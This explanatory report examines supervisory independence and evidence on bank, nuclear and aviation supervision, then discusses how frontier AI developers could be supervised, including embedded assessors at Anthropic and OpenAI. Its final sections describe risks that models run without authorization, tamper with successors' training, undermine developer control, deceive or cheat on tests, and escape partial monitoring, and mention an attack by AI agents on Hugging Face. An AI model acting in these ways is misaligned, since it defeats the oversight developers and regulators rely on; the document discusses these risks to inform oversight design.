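Sowerbutts (2025) reports in *Regulatory independence and financial stability* that the International Monetary Fund considers supervisors' independence inadequate in 80 percent of countries. Sowerbutts, Nicolò Fraccaroli and Andrew Whitworth built an index of this independence in 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. It covers how governments appoint and remove an agency's head, whether the agency can set technical rules itself, and whether politicians approve its budget.

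On average, a one-point rise in the index went with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of a bank's loans that borrowers were failing to repay, for example from 5 percent to 4.6 percent. This estimate allows for differences in economic growth, credit growth and national financial systems. The relationship held for large and small banks and for rich and emerging economies, and was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor. A standard index of central banks' independence in setting interest rates showed no such relationship, which suggests that the protection has to cover supervision itself.

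The study cannot prove that independence caused the improvement, because a government that frees its supervisors may be improving other institutions at the same time. Crises were too rare to test whether independence prevents them, and the finding that it limits the damage during a crisis is less robust. Independence may also reduce lending, as the members of Congress feared in 2006. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020), an earlier version of the study covering 43 countries, found that banks lent less after such reforms, although their profitability did not suffer.

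### Political control since 2025

American regulators have lost much of this protection. In February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that claimed presidential control over all regulation, including by independent banking agencies. That June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC and its former chairman, without giving a cause, although the law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House said organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals.

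On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court endorsed the president's view of his powers in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It struck down the protection from dismissal that Congress had given members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The decision formally covers only that agency, but the Court found the case easy because the commission writes rules, decides cases and enforces the law. The banking agencies do all three, so Tarullo expects the ruling to reach the FDIC and the Comptroller's office. The NRC does too, so its commissioners are probably vulnerable to dismissal as well.

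The ruling changes less for the Comptroller, who never had legal protection from dismissal. Congress instead barred the Treasury Secretary from blocking the Comptroller's rules or intervening in particular cases. That gives the Comptroller only limited independence if the president can dismiss one who displeases him.

But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence because of a long tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. A footnote appears to extend that protection to the Fed's existing supervisory work, but leaves unclear whether Congress could also protect new powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

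The democratic argument for presidential control is that voters can remove a president whose regulators do badly, while officials whom nobody can dismiss may keep making the same mistakes. Tarullo accepts that Congress should probably not always succeed in binding itself. But he objects that elected politicians look only a few years ahead, so regulators who need a president's approval will tend to value a quick increase in lending over preventing a crisis that may come later.

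Even the Fed's independence did not stop its bank supervision from shrinking. In October 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Fed would cut its bank supervision staff by 30 percent. In April 2026 its supervision division told staff that every horizontal review would need specific approval. The Fed had its own funding and the strongest legal protection of any banking agency. But these protect an agency's leaders, and the Fed's leaders wanted less supervision.

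Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of paperwork. Banks had long complained that examiners issued findings about trivial faults, insisted on one "best practice" when a bank's own method worked equally well, and in effect tightened requirements without the public consultation that a new rule needs. The complaint has some merit, since many of SVB's 31 open findings were unrelated to its collapse.

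Tarullo agrees that supervisors should not use horizontal reviews to impose the same procedures on every bank. But requiring approval for every horizontal review goes further than preventing that. A horizontal review can reveal that ten banks are making the same bet, which ten separate supervisory teams might each consider tolerable. It is also one of the few remedies for capture that gives supervisors more information instead of less.

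Leaders who relax supervision also face less scrutiny than leaders who relax a rule. An agency must publish a proposal, give reasons and invite comments before it lowers a capital requirement. It can get a similar result through supervision by telling examiners to bring stronger proof before they act, and outsiders may never learn which cases the examiners dropped. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation". Supervisors can tighten requirements in the same way, but the banks affected will notice and complain.

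### How priorities become checklists

Tarullo argues that even leaders who sincerely want rigorous supervision can end up discouraging the judgment that makes it useful. Replacing leaders with stricter ones would therefore not solve everything.

The leaders of a large agency cannot follow what hundreds of examiners do each day, and they may worry that some are missing problems or avoiding conflict. They can also see industry trends that a team at one bank would miss. For both reasons, they set priorities for their examiners. For example, if many banks are expanding quickly into a new kind of loan, every team must check whether its bank can manage the risk.

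Priorities accumulate, and they become a checklist once managers set up procedures to confirm that teams have covered them all. Suppose a team has 40 weeks of examination time a year and eight priorities that take four weeks each. That leaves eight weeks to examine anything that looks odd at its own bank. Adding two more priorities, even sensible ones, would use up those eight weeks.

Examiners also have personal reasons to stick to the list. One who neglects a priority to follow a hunch risks a reprimand, especially if the neglected subject later causes trouble. One who asks to act on something outside the list may be turned down, and if the bank finds out, it may stop taking that examiner seriously. But an examiner who stuck to the list can say they followed instructions if the bank fails because of a risk that wasn't on it.

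An inspector general may still blame the examiner after a failure. Tarullo has asked many supervisors why this does not worry them more. They generally answered that a bank's failure is unlikely and far off, while displeasing the agency's leaders has immediate consequences. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts much the same behavior, with the checklist as the task the employer can measure.

As a result, a supervisor can be too strict and too lax at the same time. Examiners look hard at every listed subject and may issue findings on small faults to prove they did the work. Nobody has time to look for dangers that the leaders did not foresee, although finding them is the main reason to have supervisors as well as rules.

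Tarullo bases his account on his experience and conversations, not on a systematic study. He thinks SVB's case is consistent with it, but the case supports only part of his argument. Interest-rate risk and liquidity were familiar subjects, since both have their own grades in the CAMELS system. The examiners looked at them but concentrated on procedures, then took too long to act. That fits his description of cautious employees waiting for approval better than his description of a danger missing from the list.

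### Accountability that leaves room for judgment

Paying examiners by results is difficult, although it would seem to avoid checklists. One proposal would tie their bonuses to the market price of shares and debt in the banks they examine. But investors cannot price a danger that a bank has hidden, and finding hidden dangers is the examiner's job. A bank may also fail years after the responsible examiner has left, and so many officials share in each decision that nobody could fairly divide the credit or blame.

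Publishing more of what supervisors tell banks would help outsiders notice inconsistent treatment, but not problems the supervisors had missed. It might also lead supervisors to put less in writing.

After the 2007–2009 crisis, the Fed tried a more promising approach to supervising the eight largest American banking groups. It set up committees that brought together the supervisory teams for different banks, senior supervisors, and specialists in markets and economic research. An examiner could raise a half-formed worry with these colleagues before making a formal request that a superior might refuse. This made raising concerns less risky for the examiner's career. It also gave the examiner access to people who might recognize the danger, which the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not have. But the committees took many experienced staff, so the Fed could not easily extend the approach to thousands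 of smaller banks. Some participants told Tarullo that even this system had become rigid before the recent cuts.

Recording the reasons for each decision, which SVB's supervisors also needed to do, takes less effort than some other safeguards. If a bank fails after a superior rejected an examiner's concern, the record gives the examiner some protection. Supervisors can also be held responsible for their reasoning without rules that set out in advance what to look for.

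Tarullo would combine such records with an AI system that searches confidential bank data for unusual patterns. Examiners would investigate each alert and record their conclusions, and their superiors would record whether they agreed. The system could flag subjects that the agency's leaders would prefer to avoid, which examiners might not raise for fear of harming their careers. But if examiners had to answer every alert, the alerts could become another, longer checklist. The agency would have to limit the number of alerts or let examiners dismiss weak ones in a sentence.

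Agencies could also protect time for judgment by reserving perhaps a fifth of each team's hours for questions the team chooses. In the example above, that would keep the eight weeks free however many priorities the leaders added. Supervisors from elsewhere could then review a random sample of files, mostly from banks that have not failed, and ask whether the team chose sensible questions and followed up what it found. Reviewing healthy banks' files would give examiners credit for investigating a reasonable suspicion even if they found nothing, and it could expose a lax or captured team while there was still time to replace it.

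## Measuring whether supervision reduces risk

To measure whether supervision reduces risk at banks, researchers have to estimate how the same banks would have behaved with less of it. Reviewing the files of healthy banks can show whether supervisors asked sensible questions, but not whether supervision made the banks safer. Economists have made these estimates for American banks in several ways, and most of their results suggest that supervision reduces risk, though mainly of ordinary kinds.

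### Why simple comparisons mislead

The obvious test is to compare heavily supervised banks with lightly supervised ones. It gives absurd answers, because supervisors spend the most time where they expect trouble. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential records of more than 200,000 bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. The averages show how attention rises as a bank approaches failure:

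| Banks | Days between examinations | Length of an examination in days |
|---|---|---|
| All banks | 415 | 31 |
| Within five years of failure | 256 | 44 |
| Within one year of failure | 177 | 51 |

Someone who took these figures at face value might conclude that examinations destroy banks.

Nobody can observe the failures that supervisors prevented. The failures that do happen are uncommon. About 550 of roughly 10,000 banks failed in those years, and very large banks seldom fail. Researchers therefore often study bad loans or swings in profit instead. But supervisors affect these figures too, because a strict supervisor can make a bank look worse by making it admit its losses. Correia and colleagues found that banks often correct their published accounts just after an examination, and that these corrections can account for up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last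 five years.

Another obstacle is that supervisors keep their ratings and records of examiners' hours confidential. As a result, most of the studies below have at least one author who works at the Federal Reserve, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. It is reassuring that some of these studies report unflattering results about supervisors, but Federal Reserve employees are still not independent judges of their employer.

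The best studies get around the first problem by finding banks that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their risk.

### Being large in a small district

The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies of banks through 12 regional districts, whose borders date from a 1913 law. In December 2014, the largest company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would rank near the top in St. Louis but far down in New York.

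Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, hypothesized that each district's senior supervisors concentrate on its few largest companies. Examiners' time reports from 2006 to 2014 confirmed this. The top five companies in each district, plus any others close in size to the fifth, received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. The researchers then matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower by size in other districts.

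The companies with more supervision had bad-loan ratios roughly 15 to 25 percent lower than their matches. Their profits and share prices were also steadier, and the advantage was greater in downturns. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours were associated with earnings that were 9 to 10 percent less volatile, and that this protects a bank about as well as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. They found no significant loss of growth or profit. If closer supervision also makes banks report bad loans more honestly, the real improvement may be larger than measured.

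The main doubt is whether a high local rank brings other advantages. The biggest bank in a small district may face weaker competition and so have more to lose from a reckless bet. The researchers tried to allow for this but could not rule it out. They also could not tell which of the supervisors' activities made the difference. The comparison left out the very largest banks, because a $2 trillion bank has no match in another district, so the results do not cover the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

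The economists Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend modeled how supervisors divide their time among banks. Hirtle and colleagues found a pattern consistent with that model: a larger bank needs more supervision, but each additional billion dollars of assets adds less to the need. Hours are limited, so a bank tends to get fewer when others in its district need more. Comparing individual banks can show that extra hours helped the banks that received them, but not that the district's supervisors divided their time well.

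### When the supervisors quit

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, which supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states, moved to Dallas. The official reason was better transportation, including more direct flights. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned because they did not want to move, and almost all of the rest were clerks or junior assistants. The two remaining field agents divided 550,000 square miles between them and tried to monitor almost 500 lenders.

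Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated this as an accidental experiment. They compared federally chartered lenders in the five states with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. Congress had recently allowed both groups to make riskier kinds of property loans. They estimate that by the end of 1985, the loss of supervision had raised the share of assets in these riskier investments by more than 7 percentage points. The average lender's capital was only about 3.5 percent of its assets, so losing half of the additional investment would have wiped out that capital.

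The lenders also grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their capital. More of them later failed, and the government took longer to close the insolvent ones, which made the failures more expensive for taxpayers.

Several findings count against the obvious alternative explanation, the falling price of the oil on which Texas and Louisiana depended. The same pattern appeared in a comparison of Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. Texas lenders did not behave differently from others in the district. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not show the pattern. The shift into risky property also stopped in early 1986, when the other districts agreed to lend the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive work.

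This is the most convincing evidence that supervisors restrain risk more than written rules alone do. But the case is extreme, because the lenders went nearly two years with hardly any supervision while they had new freedoms and little of their owners' money at stake. It therefore doesn't show what will happen if the Federal Reserve cuts its supervision staff by 30 percent. Hirtle and colleagues cite research on a milder change, the closing of nearby supervisory offices, after which banks also became riskier and less profitable.

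### Two examiners for the same bank

Many banks with state charters have a federal and a state supervisor, who take turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. Congress encouraged this arrangement in 1994 to spare banks from duplicate examinations. The arrangement also let researchers compare two supervisors of the same bank, because the turns follow a set schedule regardless of the bank's condition.

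*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state examinations of banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered a bank's CAMELS rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest for the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgment. When federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios.

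State examiners were more lenient than federal ones, especially when the local economy was weak, which is when a close examination would be most useful. The researchers attribute this mainly to concern for local jobs and to a lack of money and trained staff. They found no sign that examiners were trying to get jobs at banks, which agrees with Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's study of examiners' careers.

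States with more lenient regulators also had more bank failures. This result is less certain than the comparison of ratings, because a state that cannot afford good examiners may have other problems that hurt its banks. The rotation shows that the two agencies applied the same scale differently, but it doesn't show how strict either should have been.

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study the effects of strict supervision in a crisis. Some banks happened to be due for a federal examination early in the 2008 crisis, while similar banks were due for a state one. Supervisors soon became so busy that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled. Whether a bank's first examination was federal or state therefore affected how strictly supervisors treated it for the rest of the crisis.

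Banks that started under stricter supervisors admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a group where the average failure rate was 3.4 percent. Supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes, so the higher failure rate isn't necessarily evidence against strict supervision. Stricter supervisors closed banks about a year sooner, which was associated with a reduction in the deposit insurance fund's losses of about 9 percent of the failed banks' assets. The average loss was about 23 percent of assets.

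A count of failures is a poor measure of supervision because strict supervision can reduce failures or increase them. In the 1980s, weak supervision led to more failures because lenders had time to take new risks. In 2008, the bad loans already existed, and strict supervisors increased the number of failures by refusing to let damaged banks keep operating. This also reduced lending during a recession, including in categories where few borrowers were defaulting.

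João Granja and Christian Leuz studied the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient regulator that had overseen Washington Mutual before it became the largest bank failure in American history. Other agencies took over the office's work after the crisis. As Correia and colleagues summarize the study, supervision prompted banks to correct poor management and lending practices, and they then lent more. The economy was recovering and other reforms were taking effect at the same time, so it is difficult to credit supervision with all of the improvement. Still, together with the results from the Fed's districts, the study suggests that strict supervision need not reduce lending if it comes before banks are in trouble.

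### Strictness over the business cycle

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, found that examiners tended to be easier to please when banks were expanding, which is when supervisors trying to restrain risk should be hardest to please. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023, in which examiners gave grades from 1 (the best) to 5.

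They first built a model that predicts each grade from the company's previous grade, its financial figures and, where available, its share price. The model explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in grades. They then rounded each predicted grade to a whole number and subtracted it from the actual grade. If the model predicts 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the examiner gives a 3, the examiner was one grade tougher than expected.

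Examiners were most lenient during the 2007–2009 crisis, when their ratings averaged 0.28 of a grade below the prediction. They were strictest in 2014, when ratings averaged 0.08 above it, and became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. *Is there cyclical bias in bank holding company risk ratings?* (Curry, Fissel and Hanweck, 2008) found some evidence of similar examiner bias in several periods between 1986 and 2003, when examiners sometimes departed from their standards as economic conditions changed.

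The size of these swings is uncertain because the model depends on the assumption that the same financial figures deserved the same grade throughout the 19 years. Examiners may have had good reason to read a given capital ratio differently in 2008 and in 2014. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that the effect of an examiner's distance from the bank stayed stable over time, but that does not test the assumption directly.

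The same data can help test whether an examiner's judgment adds anything to the numbers. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues warn in *Noisy Experts?* (2024) that discretion can introduce costly noise, meaning differences that depend on who is judging. Beyhaghi and colleagues found some of this noise. An examiner who graded other banks one step more harshly than predicted tended to grade the next bank about a quarter of a step more harshly than predicted.

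But they also found that examiners departed further from the model when they could more easily learn things the published figures did not show. The average departure was 0.22 of a grade. It was about 15 percent smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank, and about 12 percent smaller when the examination was done off site. It was also smaller at companies with publicly traded shares, where more information is already public. Random prejudice would not obviously produce these differences.

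After a grade one step tougher than predicted, a company's assets were about 5.9 percent lower the next year and its capital ratio was slightly higher. This does not prove that the examiner was right, because a bad grade brings restrictions whether or not the bank deserves it. The results for lenient grades are stronger evidence, because nothing forces a bank to make worse loans after a generous grade. Bad loans still rose by 0.1 percentage points of assets, from an average of 1.3 percent. This small increase suggests that some generous examiners had missed or excused a real problem.

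### Familiar risks and new ones

Supervisors are good at recognizing a bank that is already in trouble. In the data that Correia and colleagues used, CAMELS ratings could identify about three-quarters of the banks that would fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of the others. Part of this accuracy comes from supervisors' own decisions to close banks they had rated badly. At longer horizons, when supervisors would have more time to act, simple measures from the banks' accounts predicted failure better than the ratings.

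The rise in interest rates in 2022 tested supervisors on a risk that had mattered little for years. Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, studied when supervisors lowered banks' grades for sensitivity to market risk. Before the Fed began raising rates, supervisors downgraded about 6 percent of the banks they examined, regardless of exposure to rising rates. Afterward, they downgraded 16 percent of the most exposed fifth of banks and 8 percent of the least exposed. By then, most banks had disclosed large losses on their bonds.

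Supervisors recognized the risk late. They did not appear more likely to downgrade banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, as Silicon Valley Bank did, although some estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Federal supervisors were no quicker than state supervisors this time.

Gopalan and Granja also estimated that if supervisors had started downgrading banks two quarters earlier, those banks would have avoided about $9.4 billion in losses on their securities, only 1 percent of their core capital. Earlier downgrades would have achieved little unless supervisors had also demanded bigger changes.

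### Reactors and airliners

The evidence on nuclear inspection and aviation delegation is much thinner. The NRC inspects every operating reactor, so researchers have no uninspected reactors to compare them with. Serious accidents are also too rare to use as a measure of whether supervision reduces risk.

Suppose better inspection halved the chance of core damage, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000 per reactor per year. A country with 95 reactors would then expect one accident about every 420 years instead of every 210. Its chance of going ten years without an accident would rise only from about 95 percent to about 98 percent, so a decade without one would be little evidence that inspection had improved.

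Regulators can instead count less serious events, such as emergency shutdowns at reactors or production defects in airplanes. The NRC's figures have improved, but the cause could be inspection, better equipment or more experienced operators. The FAA's alternate-week trial at Boeing, which resembles the bank examiners' rotation, is a better test of supervision, though it covers only checks on finished airplanes.

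Counting smaller events also assumes that whatever reduces them will reduce disasters too. Sometimes it will, since a careless plant may have more faults of every size. But Davis-Besse had good ratings while a disaster was developing there. The bank studies show that more attention from supervisors reduces bad loans, volatile profits and ordinary failures, which happen often enough to measure. Using these studies to argue that supervisors would prevent a catastrophe requires the same assumption. They provide little evidence about a danger that has never occurred, including a first serious accident with an AI system.

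Regulators could learn more by changing supervision at some sites before others. The NRC, for example, could have introduced its 2026 cuts at randomly chosen plants first and compared their emergency shutdowns and equipment failures with those at the remaining plants. It would have had to leave out inspection findings, because they can fall either when a plant becomes safer or when inspectors spend less time looking.

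## What access and powers a supervisor of AI developers would need

Nobody could run such a trial on frontier AI developers, which train the most capable models, because no government supervises them as closely as the NRC supervises reactors. In autumn 2026 two of these developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. The assessors have considerable access but no power to make either company act.

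### Proposals for supervising developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Developers would send regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could follow up on anything that worried them. At first, supervisors would mostly share good safety practices among companies. They would use their stronger powers, up to revoking a license, only if they later found a serious risk. Wills concludes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meet his strict test for supervision, because no other form of regulation would control the risks without giving up the benefits.

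Supporters of dedicated continuous supervision would also assign each developer a permanent team of officials to monitor it all year. Officials who examined a developer only when it released a model would miss what happened between releases. Permanent teams are expensive, so they make sense only where failures would do great harm and there are few firms. Frontier AI has few firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten in the United States.

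Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover companies instead of particular models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from new training methods and from extra computing time spent on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

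Computing power is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 0.6 × 10^26 calculations to train a model and another 0.5 × 10^26 to generate the text it trains on. The model crosses the threshold only if the second figure counts toward the total. Lawmakers would have to settle many such questions, including how to treat failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Developers could also arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

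Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research. The law could then cover activities that aren't tied to a single model, such as protecting research secrets or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. They do not say how strict the requirements should be. Spending is also a proxy, and it could miss a small company that cheaply copies a dangerous model. But a developer could hardly stay at the frontier while spending less than the threshold, so this proxy is harder to game. Wills's licensing scheme would work better with a spending trigger.

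*From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and colleagues, proposes that the law start with broad principles for safe development, while regulators closely watch how developers follow them and the government quickly builds its expertise. Regulators could turn the principles into specific rules as they learn which practices work. This order suits a field with few proven safety practices, but officials would have to rely most on their own judgment in the early years, when they had the least experience.

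### What a supervisor would need to see

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late because some of the worst risks could arise while a developer uses a model internally. A model with harmful goals might, for example, run without authorization on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

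The group's main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

A supervisor would therefore need access to models that the developer has not released, including copies saved at different stages of training. It would also need versions without safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack might still be able to carry one out if somebody removed its safeguards. Some of this is already practical. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the raw reasoning that the models wrote before answering.

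The supervisor would also need the developer's own test results, including full transcripts as well as scores. It could not repeat every test, so it would do better to first examine how the developer looks for risks and then rerun tests whose results seemed surprising. Incident reports should include near misses and minor faults, because at Davis-Besse the warning sign was how often small problems recurred.

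Access to training plans would let officials ask questions before a developer had spent money on a training run. A plan could state how large the next run will be, which tests the developer will do during it and what result would make the developer stop. Officials would also need to know how much of the research AI systems are doing, because a developer that hands its research to AI could improve its models much faster than it assumed in its safety reviews.

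A supervisor would still need to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Internal messages matter for the same reason. A supervisor should be able to approach any employee without asking the company first, and employees should be able to approach the supervisor. Boeing's unit members had no obvious way to tell the FAA about their doubts.

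Supervisors could usually do without the details of training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets and often of little use in judging whether a particular model is safe. An exception is judging the pace of automated research, which nobody can do without knowing what the AI systems have contributed.

### What a supervisor would need to be able to do

Suppose officials discover that a developer's monitoring software covers only 80 percent of the AI agents working on its research. They could ask why and require full coverage within 30 days. If the developer missed the deadline, they could bar it from adding agents until it complied. If the unmonitored agents were already doing something dangerous, officials would need the power to stop them the same day.

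To avoid delays like those at Silicon Valley Bank, each step would need a deadline and a named official responsible for the decision.

A short pause in training should require less evidence than closing a bank, because the developer can resume from a saved copy of the model. Suppose a run costs $500 million over 100 days. A ten-day pause would leave at most about $50 million of computing idle, and less if the developer used the machines for something else. The developer could lose more if a competitor moved ahead during the pause, so long pauses should require stronger evidence and perhaps apply to competitors with the same problem.

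The power to stop a release matters most for models that anyone can download, because once thousands of people have copies, neither the developer nor the government can recall them all. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still withdraw it after release, much as the FAA can ground an airliner.

### What the law allows

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a supervisor such powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and ask for access to its source code. It can require a developer to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2, 2026 as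 the date the Commission could start using these powers.

But the AI Act mostly exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's authority over models that developers use only internally is therefore much less certain, although some of the worst risks could arise from that use. The act does not provide for resident inspectors either.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from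 using their models internally.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* under the California law, and the document also describes how the company meets European requirements. It covers loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

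New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That could eventually bring experienced supervisors into AI oversight. But neither state's law gives officials a general right to read internal documents and question staff, or the power to halt training or a release.

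No federal law fills the gap. Companies have pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also depends on developers' cooperation. It can publish its findings within the terms it has agreed, but it cannot compel a developer to provide a model or delay a launch.

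### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The company announced the first such arrangement on October 15. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

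Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026). METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

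METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

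The first results show how much redactions can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not only the narrow categories it had described in October. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

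METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. A bank examiner who reached a similar conclusion could lower a rating or demand changes, whereas METR could only publish its opinion and leave Anthropic to decide how to respond.

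Before the details came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave. He also quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. The published disagreement is some evidence that METR can remain critical despite these ties. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority, since no law requires the company to keep the arrangement.

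### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named four embedded assessors, which are outside organizations whose staff work inside the company by agreement. Each has a limited task:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice |
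| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) to date |
| Transluce | Examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. He welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the program falls well short of Altman's promise, and he compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI.

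Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The nonprofit's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. It reviews the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

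The restriction on internal models is the most serious. Transluce may study models that OpenAI has chosen not to release, but it cannot publish any results about them, so the public would not learn if one were dangerous. The full report still goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take its complaints there. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A supervisor with legal powers should keep a similar record, because it would show whether a company was getting harder to examine.

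OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo Research may talk to. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. An engineer with a serious worry would probably hesitate to raise it on these terms. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages either.

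OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution is understandable because the pilots are new. Transluce plans a broader assessment for early 2027, which will be a fair test of whether OpenAI meant the restrictions to be temporary.

The table compares the terms of two of these arrangements with those of the NRC's resident inspectors and Boeing's unit members.

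| | NRC residents | Boeing unit members | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The NRC, which recovers most of its costs from plant owners | Boeing | METR | Transluce, though OpenAI provides computing and workspace |
| Who can end access? | The NRC | Boeing or the FAA | Anthropic | OpenAI controls access, and the pilot lasts six weeks |
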